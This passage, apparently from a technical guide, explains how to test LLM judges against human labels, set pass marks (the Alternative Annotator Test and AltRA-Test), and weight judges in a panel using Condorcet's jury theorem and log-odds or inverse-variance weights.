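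GPT-5 recovered only 21% of the possible gain when choosing among four answers per prompt, despite a respectable-looking correlation of 0.47 with these scores. It picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Some prompts get good answers from every model, and others get bad answers from every model. A judge whose scores reflect this will have a higher overall correlation, but that doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Given these figures, the ability to tell apart answers to the same prompt contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47.

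Ties made things worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two-thirds of the pairs tied. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found pervasive ties when judges score one answer at a time, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same answer. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But comparisons did worse than scores in a stricter test with four answers, which compared every answer with every other and accounted for the tokens used.

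Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation, the usual measure, ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. The usual measure would therefore have worked for choosing the best of these judges, but it could mislead an organiser deciding whether a judge is good enough. Admitting every judge with a correlation above 0.45, for example, would include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recovered less than a quarter of the possible gain.

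### Using other models to choose the items

Ratings from models cost far less than ratings from people, so Unell and colleagues use them to decide which items people should label. Suppose there are 300 summaries and enough money for 25 human labels. Their method, Metric Match, works like this:

1. The candidate judge and several other models rate all 300 summaries.
2. The program computes the candidate's average agreement with the other models over all 300. Say it is 0.60.
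3. It draws 20 random sets of 25 summaries and computes the same figure for each set.
4. It keeps the set whose figure is closest to 0.60, and people label only those summaries. The candidate's agreement with people on that set is the estimate.

A random set might contain too many easy summaries, on which everyone agrees. The candidate's agreement with other models would then be unusually high, and Metric Match would probably reject the set. The method assumes that sets which misrepresent a judge's agreement with other models also tend to misrepresent its agreement with people. This can fail if the models all get some of the same items wrong, because matching their agreement with each other doesn't prevent a set from having too many or too few of those items. The organisers can't check the assumption without buying more human labels, which they were trying to avoid.

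Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, using between 5 and 50 labels at a time. Its average error was 18.7% lower than that of random choice, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. But it beat random choice in only 53.8% of individual trials, and in about 50% of those with 50 labels. Someone who runs an exam only once should therefore expect little benefit, especially if the exam is large.

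Metric Match also estimates the reliability of one judge at a time, and Unell and colleagues don't claim that it can select the best judge. If each candidate had its own set of items, differences between the sets could affect how the candidates rank. For an exam with many candidates and 200 items, a random or stratified sample is still the sensible choice.

### Public benchmarks as exams

A public benchmark already has an answer key, so the organisers can avoid labelling. But the key may not measure what they need, and the items may have leaked into the candidate judges' training data.

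LLMBar, from 2023, has 419 pairs of outputs in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't, although the wrong one may look more polished. Experts agreed on 94% of the pairs, so the labels are unusually clear. JudgeBench, from 2024, pairs a right answer with a wrong one on hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. (The similarly named JUDGE-BENCH is a separate collection of human ratings.) In most of RewardBench 2, from 2025, the judge must find the one good answer among four, in areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. This is closer to best-of-N selection than comparing pairs is, and guessing gets only 25%.

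JudgeBench was hard for the judges of its time. GPT-4o got about 57% right, when guessing gives 50%, and the early reasoning model o1-preview got about 75%. These scores are poor guides to how current judges would do. A judge that can solve the problem itself can usually spot the wrong answer, so as models improve at mathematics and coding, the benchmark should become easier and less useful for telling the strongest candidates apart.

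Unell and colleagues note that JudgeBench focuses on objective correctness because people's stylistic preferences can mislead a judge. That suits an exam for judges of mathematics, but it leaves out most of what matters in a summary. Readers can strongly prefer one of two accurate summaries because it explains why the news matters. JudgeBench has no such pairs, because one answer in each pair is always wrong. A high JudgeBench score is evidence that a judge can catch errors, but the organisers still need their own human labels to test whether the judge shares their readers' preferences.

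### A 200-item exam for summarisation judges

Suppose a news organisation wants a panel to compare summaries of its articles by six models. Each exam item is an article with two summaries, and the organisers choose 200 pairs:

| Pairs | How the organisers choose them | Who supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Random recent articles, with two models drawn at random | Readers |
| 60 | Two models that readers rated equally highly in a small pilot | Readers |
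| 40 | One accurate summary and one with a factual error | Trained checkers |

To find the 40 errors, staff screen ordinary summaries and count how many they read, to learn how common such errors are. Two checkers then independently review both summaries in each pair, and a third settles any disagreement. Readers don't vote on these pairs, because they might prefer a lively summary with a mistake in it.

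Twelve readers each label 40 of the other pairs, giving three labels per pair. They can choose either summary or "about equally good", which they are told to use only when either choice would be reasonable. Three labels per pair is a compromise, because the organisers want to know both how good each judge is and which is best. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test for LLM judges, used three ratings per item and recommends at least 100 items. The exam needs 480 reader labels and 160 expert checks. At five minutes each, that is about 53 hours of work, plus time for screening and settling disagreements.

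Each judge sees every pair in both orders, with the same three options as the readers. Its score on each pair the readers rated is the share of readers who gave the same answer, averaged over the two orders. If two readers prefer the first summary and the third prefers the second, a judge scores two-thirds of a point for choosing the first and one-third for choosing the second. Suppose the readers are unanimous on 100 pairs and split two to one on 60. A judge that always sides with the majority will then score 87.5%, while a reader compared with the other two will average 75%. A judge's score is better compared with these two figures than with 100%, which no judge could reach.

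The organisers report the three groups separately, so that good results on ordinary pairs can't hide a judge's failure to catch errors. They also check the effect of length. If the majority preferred the longer summary in 104 of the readers' 160 pairs, a judge could match the majority 65% of the time by always picking the longer one. It would be wrong on the other 56 pairs, so those need a separate score.

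## Setting the pass mark

The organisers can set the pass mark for candidate judges at a fixed score, such as PRE's 60%, or base it on how well people agree with each other on the same items. A fixed score is simpler, but many judges pass or fail a short exam by chance, and the same score can be good on one task and poor on another.

### How often a fixed cutoff gets it wrong

Suppose a judge would agree with the human labels on 65% of all the items it could ever see. On an exam of 50 random items with a 60% pass mark, it needs 30 right. The probability that it fails is

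P(fail) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(50−k), summed over k from 0 to 29

or 18.6%. If the organisers require more than 60%, the judge needs 31 right and fails 27.4% of the time. With 200 items, the two figures fall to 6.1% and 8.0%. The next table gives the chance of a wrong decision for four judges when a score of exactly 60% is a pass.

| Judge's true agreement | Wrong decision | 50 items | 200 items |
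|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Passes | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| 55% | Passes | 28.6% | 8.8% |
| 65% | Fails | 18.6% | 6.1% |
| 70% | Fails | 4.8% | 0.1% |

More items help with all four of these judges, but a judge whose true agreement is exactly 60% will pass about half the time however many items the exam has.

The organisers can reduce false passes by setting a mark that a judge with 60% true agreement would rarely reach by luck. To keep that judge's chance of passing below 5%, they need to require 37 right out of 50 (74%). This also causes more false failures, and the judge with 65% true agreement now fails 88% of the time. With 200 items, a mark of 132 (66%) gives the same protection against false passes. A strict mark makes sense if there are plenty of candidates, since losing a good one then matters little.

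### What 60% means when people disagree

Even when measured without error, a judge's 60% agreement with a typical person is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. If two people agree on 65% of items, the judge is nearly as good as another person. If two people agree on 95%, the judge disagrees with people eight times as often as people disagree with each other.

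Real tasks vary even more than this. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) collected ten datasets with several human labels per item. Two crowd workers agreed 33% of the time when sorting word associations into 16 types and 86% of the time when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, so no single cutoff could suit both tasks.

The Judge's Verdict benchmark instead measures each judge against the agreement among people. Han and colleagues had three annotators score 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with a reference answer, and gave 54 models the same task. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models reached it. The researchers then averaged each model's kappa with the three humans and calculated

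z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of humans. The human average was 0.801. The 23 models with a z between −1 and 1 counted as "human-like". Another 4 had a z above 1 and counted as "super-consistent", because they agreed with people unusually well. That made 27 passes.

The correlation screen was unnecessary, since all 18 models that failed it also had z-scores below −2. The limit on z mattered much more. A limit of 0.5 would have cut the number of passes to 18, and a limit of 1.96 would have raised it to 33.

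The standard deviation is the weak point of this method. It comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of humans, and measures how much those pairs differ, not how much luck affected the judge's score. If the three pairs happened to have almost identical kappas, σ would be tiny, and a judge slightly below them would fail badly.

The published results are also inconsistent with the formula. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754, which can't happen if every judge is compared with the same human mean and standard deviation. Han and colleagues describe the human average as varying with the judge in the group. This may explain the reversal, but it would mean the pass mark wasn't the same for every judge.

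### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test that compares the judge with each human separately and allows for luck. It works like this:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the left-out rater.
2. Let ρ_J be the proportion of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the left-out rater's, and ρ_H the proportion on which the rater's share is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count towards both.
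3. Test whether ρ_J is greater than ρ_H − ε, where ε is an allowance in the judge's favour.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. Divide the number of raters the judge has beaten by the total number of raters. The result is the winning rate, ω, and the judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

If the labels are numbers, the first step uses the distance from the other raters' scores (the root mean squared error) instead of the share of those raters who gave the same label.

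The third step is a paired t-test. For each item, let d be 1 if the rater is closer to the others, −1 if the judge is closer, and 0 for a tie. The average of d is ρ_H − ρ_J, and the test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of items. A large negative value is evidence for the judge.

The correction in the fourth step is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

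(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

The judge beats the rater with the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and every rater with a smaller p-value.

The allowance ε is there because a judge is much cheaper than a person, so organisers may accept one that is slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They recommend at least three raters and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. For the t-test to be reliable, each rater must have labelled at least 30 items.

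Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara mark the same 50 summaries as acceptable or unacceptable. They are unanimous on 26 summaries and split two to one on 24. The judge matches the unanimous verdict 20 times out of 26 and sides with the majority 20 times out of 24. With ε = 0.15, the results are:

| Left-out rater | Judge closer | Rater closer | Tie | ρ_J | ρ_H | t | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
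| Ann | 10 | 6 | 34 | 0.88 | 0.80 | −2.88 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 37 | 0.88 | 0.86 | −2.34 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Cara | 3 | 6 | 41 | 0.88 | 0.94 | −1.50 | 0.070 | 0.027 |

On the six summaries where the judge contradicted all three people, each rater is closer than the judge. The judge is closer where it sided with the majority against the left-out rater, which happened ten times with Ann, seven with Ben and three with Cara. It beats Ann and Ben but not Cara, so its winning rate is 2/3 and it passes.

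The judge passed narrowly. If it had sided with Ben on one of those seven summaries, the p-value for Ben would have been 0.0185, slightly above the threshold of 0.0182. The winning rate would then have dropped to 1/3, and the judge would have failed. It would also have failed without the allowance, because with ε at zero it would have beaten nobody.

### What the test found, and where it goes wrong

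Calderon and colleagues tried six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with the right prompting. The exception was a set of human comparisons of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. Most of those items had only two human labels, so excluding one rater usually left only one person to compare with.

A fixed cutoff can be misleading. GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of the word associations, but it passed because the crowd workers disagreed so much with each other. Mistral-7B matched the majority on 78% of the restaurant labels and failed, with a winning rate of 0.1. A 60% cutoff would have reversed both decisions. GPT-4o's labels for the word associations may still not be useful, since matching people who rarely agree is a low standard.

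Results also varied within a task. Undergraduates had rated images of skin lesions on five features. Every model that could read images passed on the features involving colour but did poorly on those involving shape, which is another reason to score each criterion separately.

The test's result depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, almost every model passed on almost every dataset with ε above 0.3, and almost every model failed with ε below 0.05. The suggested values of 0.1 to 0.2 lie between these extremes, where the choice of ε can determine whether a model passes. The organisers should therefore choose ε before they see the scores.

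A useless judge can also pass when most items have the same label. In one dataset, experts rated summaries from 1 to 5 for factual consistency, and 89% of the majority scores were 5. Mistral-7B also gave mostly 5s and passed, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass too, because it would tie with the left-out rater on at least 89% of items. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that the rare bad summaries count for as much in total as the common good ones.

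Organisers could also make the test easier by choosing careless raters for the judge to beat. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise publishing the agreement among raters along with the result, and using an ε of 0.1 or less when that agreement is low.

### A 50-item exam in practice

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, April 2026) shows the test in ordinary use. LLM judges rated written descriptions of what activates individual neurons, the small computing units inside a language model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose which of five descriptions best explained a neuron's response to a piece of text, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the better of two descriptions.

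For each task, three graduate students labelled 50 items, and Avrahamy and colleagues set ε at 0.15. The first judge had an average ρ_J of 0.89, against an average ρ_H of 0.81, and a winning rate of 2/3. The second had an average ρ_J of 0.897, against an average ρ_H of 0.885, and a winning rate of 3/3. Both passed, and the researchers concluded that the judges could reliably stand in for human annotators on these tasks.

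That is a strong conclusion to draw from 50 items. With three raters, the winning rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the first judge would have failed if it had beaten one fewer student. The second judge beat all three, but its average lead was 1.2 percentage points. The published averages imply a standard error of roughly 7 points for a comparison with one student, so a lead that small could easily be luck. The test supports a weaker claim, that the judge is probably not worse than each student by more than the 15-point allowance.

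The exam was too small to show that either judge was as good as the students. It was still worth running, because it would probably have caught a judge that was much worse.

A failure on such a small exam is just as hard to interpret, because a judge that fails on 50 items may still be as good as the raters. Calderon and colleagues found that the winning rate rises with the number of items, because a larger sample makes a real advantage easier to detect. With ε at 0.2, most of the best judges began to pass before 100 items, and half of them before 50. With ε at 0.1, they typically needed twice as many.

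### When different people rate different items

The Alternative Annotator Test requires a record of who gave each label, and each rater has to label a fair number of items. Crowdsourced data often don't meet these conditions, because some workers label only a handful of items and many published datasets omit the workers' identities. *AltRA-Test*, which the test's designers and three colleagues released in November 2026, needs only several human labels per item and doesn't use the raters' identities.

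It uses a bootstrap, which estimates the effect of luck by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw as many items as the exam contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels. These form the all-human panel.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the judge's. These form the mixed panel.
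4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each panel, R_human and R_mixed.
5. Calculate R_mixed − R_human + ε, where ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_human).
6. Repeat the whole process several hundred times. The judge passes if the fifth percentile of the results is above zero.

This is a non-inferiority rule. The data have to show that adding the judge doesn't reduce the panel's agreement by more than the margin ε. The margin shrinks as people agree more. If the human alpha is 0.60, ε is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.56. If the human alpha is 0.90, it can fall only to 0.89. In the earlier test, ε stays the same unless the organisers change it.

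The researchers first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answers and could make the judge either more accurate or less accurate than the people. With 100 items, 88% of the better judges passed, and with 200 items, 98% did. Fewer than 5% of the worse judges passed at any sample size they tried. These are averages over judges that differed noticeably from the people, so a judge that is only slightly better would need more items.

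They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, with up to 300 items from each. Judges that reasoned step by step before answering passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when the researchers counted each judge's best result from up to five ways of prompting, though choosing the best of several attempts favours lucky results. The dataset mattered more than the model. With step-by-step reasoning, every judge passed on the restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness where the human alpha was 0.90.

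Among judges that passed with 300 items, the median number of items needed to pass was 111. The finding that about 100 items often suffice is based on this median. It does not cover good judges that failed even with 300 items, because the calculation leaves them out.

One dataset of small photographs came with correct answers, so the researchers could check the test's decisions. People were right 94% of the time on average. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

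The simulations also included the Alternative Annotator Test and the Statistical Turing Test, which checks whether replacing one rater with the judge leaves the panel's agreement unchanged. The original Statistical Turing Test also fails a judge that raises agreement too much, so the researchers used a one-sided version for a fair comparison. When they set all three tests to pass fewer than 5% of worse judges, *AltRA-Test* passed more of the better judges than the other two did. They suggest this is because it pools all the labels, while the others split them by rater. Organisers most need this advantage when they have few items, and that is also when it was largest.

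*AltRA-Test* also has a weakness when people barely agree, because the margin is then widest. In the simulations, a judge that gave random labels began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. If it is lower, the organisers need clearer instructions or better raters before they test any judge.

A judge can also match the raters as a whole while disagreeing with some group of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with all the raters pooled. In separate tests for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A judge is more likely to fail by chance when it has to pass 13 tests instead of one, but organisers who need a judge to reflect each group's views would miss such a disagreement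 if they ran only the pooled test.

For the news organisation's exam described earlier, *AltRA-Test* is the better choice for the 160 pairs that readers label, because the older test would need twelve separate comparisons, one for each reader, on only 40 pairs each. Trained checkers have settled the answers to the other 40 pairs, so a fixed mark makes sense there, based on how many factual errors the organisation is willing to miss. Forty pairs is a small number, though. If the mark is 36 right, a judge that gets 80% of such pairs right will pass only 8% of the time, but one that gets 90% right will fail 37% of the time.

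## Turning exam scores into weights

The log-odds weights in PRE are provably the best choice when judges pick between two answers and err independently. The proof builds on an older result about why a group can be right more often than its members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet analysed a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. One answer is correct, each voter is right with the same probability p, and the voters err independently. With an odd number of voters, n, the chance that the majority is right is

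P = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n

If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of seven 71.0%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, the chance falls towards zero, so a large group of bad judges is right less often than one bad judge.

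Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots don't guarantee it, because the same evidence can mislead voters who have never spoken to each other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that LLM judges are likely to make the same mistakes because they often share training data, architectures and prompts.

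### Deriving the log-odds weight

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally accurate. Suppose instead that one judge is right 74% of the time and another 61%, and that they compare summaries A and B, which are equally likely to be better before the judges vote. The first judge votes for A. That vote had a 74% chance of occurring if A is better and a 26% chance if B is better, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.74/0.26, or 2.85. The second judge votes for B, which multiplies the odds by 0.39/0.61, or 0.64. If the judges err independently, the combined odds are 2.85 × 0.64, or about 1.82 to 1, so A has a 65% chance of being better.

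This is Bayes' rule, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(P(A | votes) / P(B | votes)) = log(π / (1 − π)) + Σ x × log(p / (1 − p))

Here π is the probability that A is better before anyone votes, p is a judge's accuracy, and x is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B. When π is one half, the first term is zero, and the panel should choose A if the sum is positive. Each judge's vote therefore has a weight of log(p/(1−p)), called the log-odds weight, and no other way of combining the votes is right more often. The weights use natural logarithms, but another base would multiply them all by the same number without changing any decision.

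People usually credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) presents the same theorem. Shapley had proved it in 1979, before learning that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew it.

Their example is a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. Log-odds weights raise this to 92.7%. With these weights, the two best members decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

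A judge's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the rest of the panel. Shapley and Grofman show this with three voters whose accuracies are 55%, 60% and 70%. The third voter outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to follow the third voter alone. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

### What the formula takes for granted

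The derivation assumes that each judge is equally accurate whichever answer is right. Suppose a judge approves 95% of good answers but rejects only half of the bad ones. It is ten times as likely to reject a bad answer as a good one, so its rejection should get a weight of log(0.50/0.05), or 2.30. Its approval should get only log(0.95/0.50), or 0.64. Its average accuracy of 72.5% would give a single weight of 0.97, which is too much for an approval and far too little for a rejection. Dietrich, in *Social Choice and Welfare*, proves a general version of the theorem that uses these likelihood ratios. In pairwise judging, the organisers can mostly avoid the problem by showing each pair in both orders, since neither position is then more likely to hold the better answer.

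The starting odds matter too. If 95% of answers are acceptable, the first term in the formula is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 in favour of acceptance. A panel of five judges with accuracies of 74%, 70%, 67%, 65% and 61% has a total weight of 3.67. To be right as often as possible, the panel should reject an answer only when all five judges vote to reject, because a single dissent brings the margin below 2.94. An organisation that considers a missed bad answer worse than a false alarm should reject on a smaller margin, but the judges' weights stay the same.

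Finally, the formula needs the judge's true accuracy, while an exam measures its agreement with fallible people. In an earlier example, judges that were right 90% and 80% of the time scored 74% and 68% against single raters who were right 80% of the time. Their true weights are 2.20 and 1.39, but the exam scores give 1.05 and 0.75. The noise in the labels makes both weights too small and also brings them closer together. If the raters' accuracy is h and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the organisers can recover the judge's accuracy from its exam score s:

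p = (s + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

They still have to estimate both h and s from a limited number of labels, so the weights will contain random error as well.

### Five judges, three sets of weights

Suppose an exam with reliable labels measured the accuracies of the five judges above. The organisers could weight each judge by its score, by how far its score exceeds 50%, or by the log-odds of its score. The totals in the table use unrounded weights.

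| Exam score | Score as weight | Score minus 0.5 | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 1.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| **Best two together** | **1.44** | **0.44** | **1.89** |
| **Other three together** | **1.93** | **0.43** | **1.77** |

With log-odds weights, the best two judges outvote the other three by 1.89 to 1.77. If the scores themselves are the weights, the other three win by 1.93 to 1.44. No other pair can overturn a majority either, so weighting by raw scores gives the same result as a majority vote for this panel. Subtracting 0.5 from each score first gives the best two a very narrow win, because it removes the credit that every judge would get for guessing.

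Letting the best two judges outvote the other three improves accuracy very little here. If the judges err independently, the best two oppose the other three on about 4.4% of items, and they are right on 53% of those. The weighted panel is right 80.5% of the time and the simple majority 80.2%, a gain of about one more correct decision in every 380. The best single judge is right 74% of the time, so nearly all the benefit comes from having a panel.

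Small changes in the weights also make no difference unless they change which judges can outvote which others. For an odd-sized panel of judges that are all better than chance, the organisers can quickly check whether log-odds weighting would ever overturn a simple majority. They compare the total weight of the lowest-weighted judges that form a bare majority with the total weight of the rest. If the bare majority has more weight, the two rules always give the same decision. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* derives the exact conditions under which this happens.

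Weights matter more when judges differ more. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Yanran Li (2026) compared several rules on JudgeBench, with 38 judges, and on RewardBench, with 104 judges, most of them reward models (models trained to score answers). Li repeatedly split each benchmark in half, fitted the weights on one half and measured accuracy on the other.

| Rule | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
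| Majority vote | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| Weights equal to accuracy | 70.7% | 91.0% |
| Log-odds weights | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Best three judges only, log-odds weights | 80.3% | 95.7% |

Log-odds weights beat a majority vote by more than three points on both benchmarks, while accuracy weights gained less than one point. But the best three judges did better than the full panel. If the judges erred independently and the weights were exact, adding judges could never lower accuracy. The full panel scored 6.4 points lower than the best three on JudgeBench, which suggests that at least one of those conditions was far from met.

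### Judges at and below 50%

A judge that is right half the time has odds of 1 and a log-odds weight of zero. Its vote is equally likely whichever answer is correct, so it contains no information. If the organisers used scores as weights, this judge would get 0.50, more than two-thirds of the weight of a judge that is right 74% of the time.

A judge that is right less than 50% of the time gets a negative weight, so the panel counts its vote for the opposite answer. In Li's version of the jury theorem, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives an extreme case in which two voters are right 80% of the time and the third is always wrong, so whenever all three agree, they are wrong. Someone who knew this could ignore the first two and do the opposite of what the third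 recommends.

With real judges, a score below 50% may just be bad luck. Li counts a judge as reliably below chance only if its score is more than two standard errors under 50%, which on a 200-item exam means 85 right or fewer. The organisers should treat a judge with 92 right (46%) as a guesser instead of reversing its votes.

Even a judge that fails this test may be wrong for a reason that applies only to the exam. On LLMBar, where some of the wrong answers look more polished than the right ones, the small model Gemma 2 9B was correct on only 41% of pairs. If a judge like this simply prefers polished writing, reversing its vote would help on LLMBar but do harm on ordinary work, where polished answers are often better. Despite the theorem, Li advises removing judges that are reliably below chance.

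Reversing a judge's vote is reasonable if the organisers know why the judge is wrong and expect the same error in real use. The most likely cause is an ordinary mistake, such as a program that swaps the labels of the two answers or a judge that treats 1 as the best score on a scale of 1 to 5. In that case, it is better to fix the program or the prompt and run the exam again.

The zero point moves when there are more than two options. If a judge spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, its weight with K possible answers is

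w = log((K − 1) × p / (1 − p))

which is zero when p is 1/K. In an exam where judges can also answer "about equally good", there are three options, so a judge that is right half the time has a positive weight of 0.69. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which estimates weights without human labels, uses a form for more than two answers and lets weights become negative.

### Adding one to the counts

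A judge that gets every exam item right has an infinite log-odds weight, and one perfect score on a short exam would turn the panel into a dictatorship. The usual remedy is to add one to the number of right answers and one to the number of wrong answers. For a judge with k right out of m, the smoothed weight is

w = log((k + 1) / (m − k + 1))

| Exam result | Plain weight | Smoothed weight |
|---|---|---|
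| 7 out of 10 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 140 out of 200 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 9 out of 10 | 2.20 | 1.61 |
| 180 out of 200 | 2.20 | 2.15 |
| 10 out of 10 | infinite | 2.40 |
| 200 out of 200 | infinite | 5.30 |

Smoothing considerably reduces the weights from a 10-item exam but hardly changes those from a 200-item exam, unless the score is perfect. A 10-item exam is still not trustworthy after smoothing, since a judge with a perfect score can outvote three judges that got 7 right each.

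*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) derives the formula by assuming that, before the exam, a judge's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Under that assumption, the smoothed weights give the panel its best chance of being right, given the exam results. The assumption is too pessimistic for most candidate judges, because it puts a new judge's expected accuracy at 50%. If earlier candidates typically scored around 65%, the organisers could start every judge with 20 imaginary answers, 13 right and 7 wrong, instead of one of each. A perfect score on 10 real items would then give a weight of only 1.19.

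Berend and Kontorovich also simulated panels of five voters to compare smoothed weights, plain log-odds weights and linear weights of p − 0.5, which approximate the log-odds curve near 50%. In one simulation, they chose accuracies that made linear weights do as badly as possible compared with the best rule. Smoothed weights did best on very short exams, and plain log-odds weights did best from about 13 items. In another, they drew the accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. Smoothed weights did best at every exam length, and plain log-odds weights needed about 60 items on average to beat linear ones. Half of the voters in this second simulation were worse than chance, though, which makes weighting look more valuable than it would be for a normal panel of LLM judges.

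When the accuracies are known exactly, Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that linear weights, p − 0.5, give an accuracy at most one-sixteenth, or about six percentage points, lower than the optimal weights. The loss occurs when one judge is nearly perfect. A judge at 99% should outvote seven judges at 65%, but with linear weights it can outvote only three.

Smoothing doesn't solve the problem of unreadable replies, such as those RWKV gave in PRE. If all 200 of a judge's replies are unreadable and count as wrong answers, its smoothed weight is still −5.30. Li instead leaves such replies out of both counts, so a judge with no readable replies has a weight of zero.

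### Numerical ratings

When some judges spread their scores more widely than others, even a plain average implicitly gives them more weight. If one judge's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and another's have a standard deviation of 5, the first will have about four times as much influence on the ranking.

Standardising each judge's scores, as Chu and colleagues do in PRE, corrects for differences in leniency and in how much of the scale each judge uses, without any human labels. The judges should rate the same outputs, or at least random samples of them. Otherwise, a judge that rates only the best model's outputs will have its high scores shifted down to a mean of zero.

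Standardising can also magnify noise. Suppose a judge gives 96 outputs a 4 and four outputs a 5. Its standard deviation is only about 0.2, so each 5 becomes +4.9, enough to outweigh the rest of the panel. The organisers should check for judges that barely vary their scores before standardising.

Leniency matters even more when the judges change from item to item. *Who Judges the Judge?* describes a system that picks a new jury for each text and takes a weighted average of the judges' raw scores, so a text could score higher just because its judges were lenient.

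After standardising, every judge has the same spread, but some are still noisier than others. The proof for PRE's log-odds weights covers votes, so for scores they are a sensible guess and not the best possible choice. If the judges' errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate weighted average uses inverse-variance weights:

w = (1/σ²) / Σ(1/σ²)

where σ² is the variance of a judge's errors, which the organisers estimate by comparing its scores with human scores on the exam. Suppose three judges have typical errors of 0.5, 1 and 1 points. Their variances are 0.25, 1 and 1, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1. The weighted average has a typical error of 0.41 points. A plain average has a typical error of 0.50, no better than the best judge alone.

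Noise in the human scores also makes these weights more equal, because it adds the same amount to every judge's measured variance. If that amount is 0.5, true variances of 0.25, 1 and 1 are measured as 0.75, 1.5 and 1.5, and the best judge gets twice the weight of each of the others instead of four times.

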